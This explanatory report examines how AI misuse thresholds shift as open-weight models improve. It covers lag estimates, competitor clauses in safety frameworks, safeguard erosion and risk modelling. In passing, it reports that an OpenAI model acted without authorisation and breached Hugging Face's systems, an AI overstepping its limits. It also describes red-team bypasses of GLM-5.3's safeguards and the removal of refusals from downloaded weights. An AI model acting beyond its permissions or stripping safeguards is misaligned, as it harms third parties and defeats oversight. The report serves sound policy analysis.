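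*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, recommends considering the ecosystem a model enters as well as the model itself. The company proposes staged releases and support for defenders, so that society is better prepared by the time anyone can download the weights. A model could therefore be too risky to release today but acceptable in six months, even if no rival had released anything in between.

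### The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built this kind of comparison into a wider procedure for open-weight releases. They recommend heavy testing for models beyond the closed frontier, standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance for models at about the same level, and light testing for models well below it.

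They give no figure for "well below". Import AI (2026) reported that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in UK government cyber tests. A developer could describe a model that far behind as either near parity with the frontier or well below it. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is at least three months behind, so it could plausibly fall into either group.

The comparison alone does not determine whether a developer may release a model. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model can have a full open-weight release with basic safety practices. A yellow model needs stronger precautions, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers only. A red model has crossed a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome, and the developer must suspend its release until it has been reassessed. They make no exception for a red model that only matches a rival, so a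 small gap would reduce the amount of testing but would not exempt a red model from suspension.

To set the thresholds, they consider four factors together:

- the environment in which people will use the model;
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with resources like those of an AI developer;
- what the model could do at its most capable, including after others have modified it;
- how well society can withstand the harm.

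A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors outweigh the fourth. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a society with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. An open-weight developer can't control the first two factors after release, so Tse and colleagues would set a lower capability limit for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. By this reasoning, an open-weight model that equals a closed rival may still be over the limit, and comparing their scores would not reveal this.

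Tse and colleagues caution that a baseline comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm a model could eventually cause. Using DeepSeek-R1 as an example, they say that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get round a model's safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. They want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the methods used after initial training, the tools the model can use or the way the company releases it. But other people will make many of the important changes to an open-weight model on their own computers, and the original developer may never learn of them.

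They also count filtering dangerous material out of the training data among the most durable defences for open-weight models, because users can't reactivate something a model never learned. This supports Moonshot's general approach. But the defence is incomplete, since a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. Moonshot's test measured the model's ability to exploit flaws under fixed conditions, so the score may not hold for attackers who bring their own expertise.

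A last caveat is that small increases can accumulate over successive releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether "cumulative capability trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release". They do not specify how often to do this, which earlier model to measure from, or how far the threshold should move. Without a fixed starting point, a developer could do every review on schedule and still compare each model only with the one before it.

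## How fast the best openly available model improves

How quickly a post-AI threshold loosens depends on how quickly free models improve. Researchers usually measure this as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a certain level and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at two to eight months. They come mainly from tests of general ability. Several groups have measured the lag for hacking, but there is very little evidence for biology.

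### Estimates of the general lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability. Item response theory, a method from exam marking, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, which puts models from different years on one scale.

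On this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so each model's lag is shortest at release. If a better model comes out every three months, the average lag is about six weeks longer than the lag at release.

The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. This lag matters little for the baseline, because an attacker can download the Chinese model instead. Earlier releases show no steady trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

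Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with its own index of many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on METR's data on how long a task AI can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on external data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the lag is under a year.

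The longest recent estimate of the lag comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, which found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected and reported, compared with eight months on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used non-public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also shows a shorter lag on public benchmarks (4 to 6 months) than on private ones (8 to 10 months). Developers can tune their models for public tests, and the questions can end up in training data.

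An evaluator who sets a post-AI baseline from public benchmarks may therefore overrate the free models, which would set the baseline too high and understate a new model's uplift.

Estimates also depend on which closed models count. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, measures the lag from the first system of any kind to reach a given level. Public systems followed within 7 to 9 months, and open-weight models within 10 to 14 months for finding and validating flaws. These are upper bounds, and the benchmarks in the review suggest about 8 months.

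Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but Raschka found that model to be further behind than Llama 3.1 405B had been. In the post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended a plot of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to the point where the gap would close. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

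None of these general figures measures misuse. The current Intelligence Index, for example, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A model could score higher on it without becoming more useful to someone planning an attack, or vice versa.

### Cyber and biology

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag for hacking directly. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a model from almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the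 lag had been 6 to 10 months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees on the short-task figure. It places the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. In Epoch's figures, the cyber lag is the longer one. Its estimate of the general lag was four months in May, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber index. A general lag is therefore a poor substitute for a cyber lag, and it isn't clear whether it would be too long or too short.

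The cyber frontier also moved abruptly in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on the Epoch index, which draws on about 15 cyber benchmarks (jc-aiwiki, 2026). In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3, the best open-weight model, reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. On 41 exploit tasks, K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which the top models achieved about 20 times.

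But K3 had raised the baseline considerably in about six weeks. GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11 and scored 24% on exploit development, compared with 32% for K3. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the kind Mythos Preview had introduced five months before.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
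|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
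| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months (2 at release) |

Neither institute gives a lag for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily and how fully the model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were correct.

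OpenAI's gpt-oss study allows a rough estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. gpt-oss came out less than four months after o3 and, after tuning, was about level with it on SecureBio's tests. It was still behind o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, so the lag on those was longer.

General science scores are weak evidence that the gap is narrow. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on one set of graduate-level questions and Mythos Preview scored 93%, but a test on which every strong model scores above 90% can't reveal much of a gap. Answering exam questions also differs from helping a novice in a laboratory. The two models were further apart on exploit development, where GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

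### Rate times lag

Suppose the best closed model improves at a steady rate of $r$ points a year, and the best open-weight model follows the same path $L$ years behind. If $F(t)$ is the closed model's score at time $t$ and $O(t)$ the open-weight model's, then

$$F(t) = F_0 + rt, \qquad O(t) = F(t-L) = F_0 + r(t-L),$$

and the gap between them is

$$F(t) - O(t) = rL.$$

The gap between the two models' scores is the rate of improvement multiplied by the lag, and it stays the same however capable both models become. If uplift follows the scores, a new frontier model will show about the same uplift over the best openly available model every year.

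The frontier score on Epoch's general index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the best openly available model lags the frontier by six months, it would be about 7 points behind. The table starts from an arbitrary score of 150 and is only an illustration, because index points don't measure harm.

| Year | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Gap over the open-weight model of year 0 |
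|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 143 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 164 | 157 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 178 | 171 | 7 | 35 |
| 3 | 192 | 185 | 7 | 49 |

A threshold of 10 points over the best open-weight model would never stop any model, but if the baseline were fixed at year 0, the same threshold would stop every frontier model from year 1 onwards.

Progress is less smooth than a constant rate of 14 points a year implies. At that rate, Epoch's four-month lag would correspond to a gap of about 5 points, but Epoch measured 8. Part of the reason may be that closed models improve in jumps, and just after a jump the lag can be short while the gap is large. For example, if the best closed score rises from 140 to 150 in May and an open-weight model scores 141 in June, the lag is only one month, because the May model was the first closed model to reach 141, but the gap is 9 points.

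The lag can shrink too, and then the baseline rises faster than the frontier. AISI's range for the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months within about a year. Based on the midpoints, open-weight models gained two and a half months on closed models in twelve months, so they improved roughly a fifth faster. Measured uplift would have fallen during that year unless the frontier had sped up.

On measures that grow by doubling, the frontier's score is $2^{L/D}$ times that of the best open model, where $L$ is the lag in months and $D$ is the doubling time in months. Mozilla's figures for closed models, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, give a ratio of 1.74. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a doubling time and an open-weight lag of 5.7 months each for offensive cyber tasks, so the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open-weight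 models can. The ratio is still two if those task lengths grow from three and six hours to three and six weeks. That growth would not cross a threshold stated as a ratio, but it would eventually cross one stated in hours.

A constant gap on an index also doesn't mean a constant gap in success rates. In the version of item response theory that CAISI uses, the gap between two models fixes the ratio of their odds of solving a task, and a gap of 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds. If the free model succeeds 10% of the time, the better model succeeds 25% of the time. At 37% the better model reaches 63%, and at 90% it reaches 96%. The difference is at least 25 percentage points only while the free model's success rate is between 25% and 50%. As models improve, the better model would therefore fall short of a 25-point threshold at first, meet it for a while, and then fall short of it permanently.

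### What attackers can actually use

All these lags end on the day the weights are released, but an attacker may need more time to start using them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates the release-date lag from the time an attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute, and both from an actual attack. If finding and setting up the substitute takes another $s$ years, the gap for that attacker is $r(L+s)$. Attackers with different values of $s$ therefore have different baselines on the same day.

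Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. At 14 index points a year, someone limited to a home computer would be up to 14 points behind the frontier, twice the gap in the illustration.

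Few people need to run the largest models themselves, because cloud companies host them and charge by use. A host can watch for abuse, which restores some of the control the developer lost by releasing the model, but attackers can choose among hosts or rent hardware and run the model themselves.

Cost is a weaker obstacle than hardware. AISI calculated that, at developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, which many criminals could afford.

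Low prices can also make up for a lag, because the same money buys more tokens. In the Lyptus study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times the token budget raised the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag. An open-weight model might gain less from a bigger budget, but tests that give every model the same budget may underrate a cheap one.

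How much a user gets out of a model also depends on skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.AI recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A novice would probably get less out of them than AISI did, and an expert would probably get more. Some novices won't know which model to choose, or that a better one came out recently.

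Safeguards affect the comparison more than any of these. CAISI tested the leading US models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public can't access those versions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks, and anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that did not work on Claude. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with theirs.

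An open-weight model can trail the frontier by six months and still be the most useful tool an attacker can get. A closed model with strong safeguards adds little or nothing for that attacker, even though it scores higher on every test. If those safeguards fail, its uplift is the full capability gap between the two models. An evaluator who uses a post-AI baseline therefore has to decide whether to compare the models as people can obtain them or with all safeguards removed, and that choice may determine whether the closed model crosses the threshold.

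### Filtering as a brake on drift

Since nobody can withdraw open-weight models, the baseline can't fall, but developers could slow its rise by keeping dangerous material out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of this idea, trained models on data with text on dual-use biology removed, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but matched unfiltered models on general tests.

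The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). This protects much better than refusals, which are often easy to train away. But the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many. A larger model may infer some of the missing knowledge, or learn it faster when a determined attacker fine-tunes it.

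Filtering training data has had mixed results in full-scale models. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss with little visible effect, while Moonshot's filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking score by 9.5 points. Cyber is probably harder to filter than biology, because the skills needed to exploit software overlap with those needed to write it, and no developer wants to remove coding skills.

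Even effective filtering delays the rise in dangerous capability without reducing its rate. If filtering lowers a model's dangerous capability by $f$ points and the underlying technology still improves by $r$ points a year, the filtered model reaches any given level $f/r$ years later. If filtering removes 7 points and the technology gains 14 points a year, the delay is six months. The baseline would stay flat for those six months, because the unfiltered models already in circulation would remain available, and then rise as fast as before.

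A single developer could also undo this by not filtering. If four of five leading open-weight developers filter and the fifth does not, the fifth developer's model sets the baseline. For example, despite Moonshot's filtering, attackers could still use DeepSeek's stronger V4.1-Flash.

If every open-weight developer did filter, thresholds for closed models would in effect become stricter. In the illustration, a 7-point loss for open-weight models would widen their gap with closed models from 7 points to 14. A closed model that had stayed under a 10-point threshold would now exceed it, because the open-weight models had become less dangerous.

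## Policies that let a developer relax when a rival is less careful

A rival's release can raise the baseline in an uplift test. Some developers' policies also let them weaken their own safeguards if another company builds an equally dangerous model and protects it less well. This can happen even if the threshold has a fixed baseline. For example, OpenAI decides whether a model is High capability for biology by comparing it with the tools of 2021. A rival can't change that classification, but it can change which safeguards OpenAI requires.

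Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, looked for such comparisons in thirteen organisations' safety frameworks in October 2025. They found explicit or implicit ones in at least six, those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta builds the comparison into its definition of critical risk, under which a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have applied the comparison to safeguards.

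### The clauses of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The April 2025 version has one for cases where another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards for that type of capability, but only if:

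- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarised the clause for the public, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism.

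The last condition is weak if the rival's model is open-weight, because almost any hosted model with working safeguards is more protective than an open-weight one. The main limit would then be the condition that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI does not define "meaningfully".

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without a public announcement.

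Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened this considerably with a clause that was still in version 2.2 as a footnote. The clause applied if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

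The Frontier Model Forum says Anthropic promised to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer", but the footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains no such promise. The footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause in that respect, although OpenAI did not commit to seeking regulation.

Version 2.2 also included a test that could become easier to pass without anyone using the footnote. Anthropic set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons against the resources available in 2023, but tested its safeguards against an undated baseline. The safeguards had to make attackers highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". If a free model already gave attackers the same information, Anthropic's safeguards could let it through and still pass.

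In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adherence to the protocols could depend on whether other developers had similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on protecting model weights from theft. Under that provision, the company may adjust the recommended security level if its model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

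The Forum quotes an earlier version of this provision, which let a developer relax based on a comparison with widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The newer wording bases this on similar models having weaker security, whether or not they have caused harm.

The argument for relaxing is more convincing for security than for refusals and monitoring. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice permits this reasoning for security when the comparison is with open models, but they are less sure that it does for other safeguards.

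### Anthropic's policy of 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave rivals' behaviour a much more prominent place. Apart from the footnote, its earlier policy had committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to do alone.

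Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic previously started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker commitments for future models and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development when it could not implement adequate safeguards, but it did not lower any safeguards already in place.

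For known chemical and biological weapons, the new policy is firmer than the old footnote. Anthropic promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include controls against theft and classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. But it only recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, which is to make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed. Meeting that standard would probably require security against theft by state-level attackers.

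The latest version, 3.4, has an appendix with three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed while its lead lasts |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall safety for its own highly capable models, and to delay until it can |
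| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that is dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons would not qualify, so the first two commitments have little direct bearing on misuse thresholds. The last commitment does apply, and it raises standards because the comparison is with the more careful developer.

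The second commitment is also fragile because Anthropic is released from it if even one relevant competitor fails to make a strong safety argument. If there were five relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of making a strong argument, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

Anthropic must also disclose more if it relies on marginal risk, meaning it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk but decides to go ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. It must then publish, in its regular risk reports, what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to secure regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy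 can normally approve these reports, but if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must do so.

These rules make a marginal-risk argument more visible than it was under the footnote. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. But Anthropic still makes both judgments itself, and external review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances or when the Trust requests it.

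Williams and Freund cautiously support the change. They doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and they point out that keeping both the pause commitment and the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that any added risk was small, even when it wasn't. They would rather Anthropic be open about what it will not do alone. Their main worry about rivals is that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

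### The developers' reason

Developers argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success using either of two models without safeguards. If one developer adds safeguards that cut the chance to 10% on its model, but every attacker can freely switch to the other, unprotected model, the chance of a successful attack is still 50% despite the developer's spending on safeguards.

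Safeguards can take a lot of computing power and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It took most of these measures to stop its own models from acting without authorisation, after one breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to what preventing misuse would require.

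Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks they reviewed in 2025 explicitly mentioned competitive disadvantage, although it is an obvious concern. They add that strong safeguards can benefit a company commercially by winning customers' trust, preparing it for regulation and protecting its reputation if something goes wrong.

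Some critics reject this reasoning altogether. They argue that if a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a second laboratory with equally poor security does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one company's share of the total risk may not be very small. If ten developers contributed equally to an intolerable risk of mass death, a tenth of that risk could still be intolerable. Critics add that treating rivals' recklessness as fixed discourages developers from agreeing to stop together.

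Defenders reply that people at careful companies mostly justify their work by the good they expect to do, rather than by how little harm they add. Anthropic's argument about safety research is partly of this kind. But to support such an argument, a company would have to show that its presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its models increase it, which it cannot do by comparing its safeguards with a rival's.

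### What a developer would have to prove

Williams and colleagues divide the claim that a developer can safely relax into three steps, each of which the developer could get wrong.

Before relaxing its safeguards, a developer must establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A developer has less access to a rival's model and may have to rely on the rival's public claims, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will have a false reason to relax.

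The developer must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and a model's answers do not reveal everything its developer has done to prevent misuse. Different techniques can also achieve the same protection. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge other developers' safeguards, since companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure their own.

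Finally, the developer must show that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It would need to decide how large an increase is meaningful, which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much. None of the frameworks explains how to do this. Even if a developer were 90% sure of each step, and the errors were independent, it would be only 73% sure of all three.

The first two steps are easier when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it, run the same tests and see how easily the safeguards can be removed. Joint testing can help with hosted models, and Anthropic and OpenAI piloted this in 2025 by testing each other's models. The last step is hard in either case, because it depends on what attackers do.

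### When misuse risk would stay level

For lower safeguards to leave misuse risk unchanged, three conditions must hold.

These policies rely on attackers knowing about the rival's riskier model, an assumption Williams and colleagues consider questionable. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and an attacker may choose a famous model over a more useful one. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards, the attacker gets help they would not otherwise have found. A developer that publicly names a rival as its reason for relaxing could also draw attackers' attention to that rival.

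These policies make sense only if attackers can easily switch to the rival's model. Williams and colleagues think this is usually true, but less so when the switch is from a hosted model to an open-weight one.

Attackers must also gain nothing from using the two models together, which is unlikely if the models have different strengths.

A simple calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Let $k$ be the share of attackers who know about the rival's model and can switch to it. Let $p_0$ be an attacker's chance of success with the careful developer's protected model, $p_1$ the chance with either model unprotected, and $c$ the extra chance from using both unprotected models together. If the careful developer removes its safeguards, the average success rate rises by

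$$(1-k)(p_1-p_0) + kc.$$

The increase is zero only if every attacker can already use the rival's model and combining the models adds nothing. Suppose 80% of attackers know about the rival's model and 80% of those can switch, so $k$ is 0.64. If $p_0$ is 10%, $p_1$ is 50% and $c$ is 10 percentage points, the average success rate rises from 35.6% to 56.4%, an increase of almost 21 points. About 14 of those points come from attackers who could not use the rival's model, and the rest come from combining the two models. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would make the increase smaller, because it would rule out removing the safeguards completely.

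The developers' argument applies even less well to other kinds of risk. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, the number of people harmed grows with the number of users, so a rival's poor safeguards don't make another company's users safer.

### How standards erode

Even with perfect assessments, a problem would remain because several companies can use the same reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden and a gradual version of this problem.

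Such policies could cause a sudden race to the bottom. Suppose five developers each block 95% of attempts at misuse, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. If the five promise only to remain more protective than the sixth, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully raise the total risk, each could weaken its safeguards until they blocked just over 20%. The least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone. This could happen even if the others neither coordinated nor wanted it, because each would face commercial pressure to relax once its competitors had.

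Risk can also build up gradually without any one company being reckless. Each developer can reasonably call its own change small, even when the changes together are large. OpenAI's condition on overall risk applies to each adjustment, and the clause doesn't limit the combined effect of several adjustments, whether one company makes them or several do. The Frontier Model Forum calls this process risk creep, but here it works through weaker safeguards as well as more capable models.

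One company's decision to relax its safeguards can also lead others to relax theirs, even when its reasons don't apply to them. Meta considers a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, provided the model is below Meta's critical threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta might therefore accept lighter safeguards, and other developers could then lower theirs because their baseline would include Meta's model. Those developers' models might not offer the benefits that led Meta to accept lighter safeguards.

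The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise safeguards at least as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to compare them. This would stop a developer from having weaker safeguards than the rest of the industry. But if the whole industry relaxed its safeguards, the minimum would fall too.

### Comparisons with other industries

European transport regulation uses a relative standard called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. A dangerous newcomer fails this test, so it does not lower the standard for the next applicant. Under a competitor clause, a dangerous newcomer can instead become a reason for others to do less. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

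Biosecurity offers a partial precedent for these policies. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the risk from one more laboratory fairly low. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, which limits how dangerous the existing work can be. Most countries have no regulator that plays the same role for frontier models.

Courts may not accept the developers' reasoning either. In cases like the asbestos worker's, some courts drop the usual requirement to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A similar case could arise if several models contributed to harming the same person.

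A developer that weakens its safeguards might be in a worse legal position than one that never had any. By adopting them, it recognised the danger, so it could not easily argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI requires of itself could also become evidence against it. Williams and colleagues regard liability as a real possibility but do not attempt a full legal analysis.

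### Whether anyone has used a clause

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause, since it would have to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and there is no sign that it has. Anthropic stated in the policy that took effect in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". An adjustment by Google DeepMind might be harder to detect, because the passages Williams and colleagues quote do not include a promise to announce one.

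In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached Critical capability for cybersecurity and introduced stricter isolation and monitoring. *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, still under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber use.

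This is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave under competitive pressure. A developer at the frontier has little opportunity to use a competitor clause, because a rival must first reach the same capability with weaker safeguards. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months on cyber tests, one could match Astra between January and April 2027. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to use the clause in response to a rival model that nobody could withdraw.

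The clause may have changed by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention what would happen to the competitor clause. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards among developers. If every leading developer had to meet the same minimum, a careful company would have less reason to want such a clause, but open-weight models released before the standards took effect would still be available without having to meet them.

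## Estimates of total risk and ways to hold a threshold still

A developer can compare its model and safeguards with every rival's and still not know how much harm AI has added in total. Researchers can estimate the total with a risk model that starts from a world without AI and then adds AI. A threshold tied to that starting point would not loosen as free models improve.

### A risk model that starts without AI

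*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first choose a scenario with a specific attacker, target and type of attack. In one of the nine, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a small company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The second step is to describe the expected annual damage as the product of four factors:

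$$R = N \times a \times p \times D,$$

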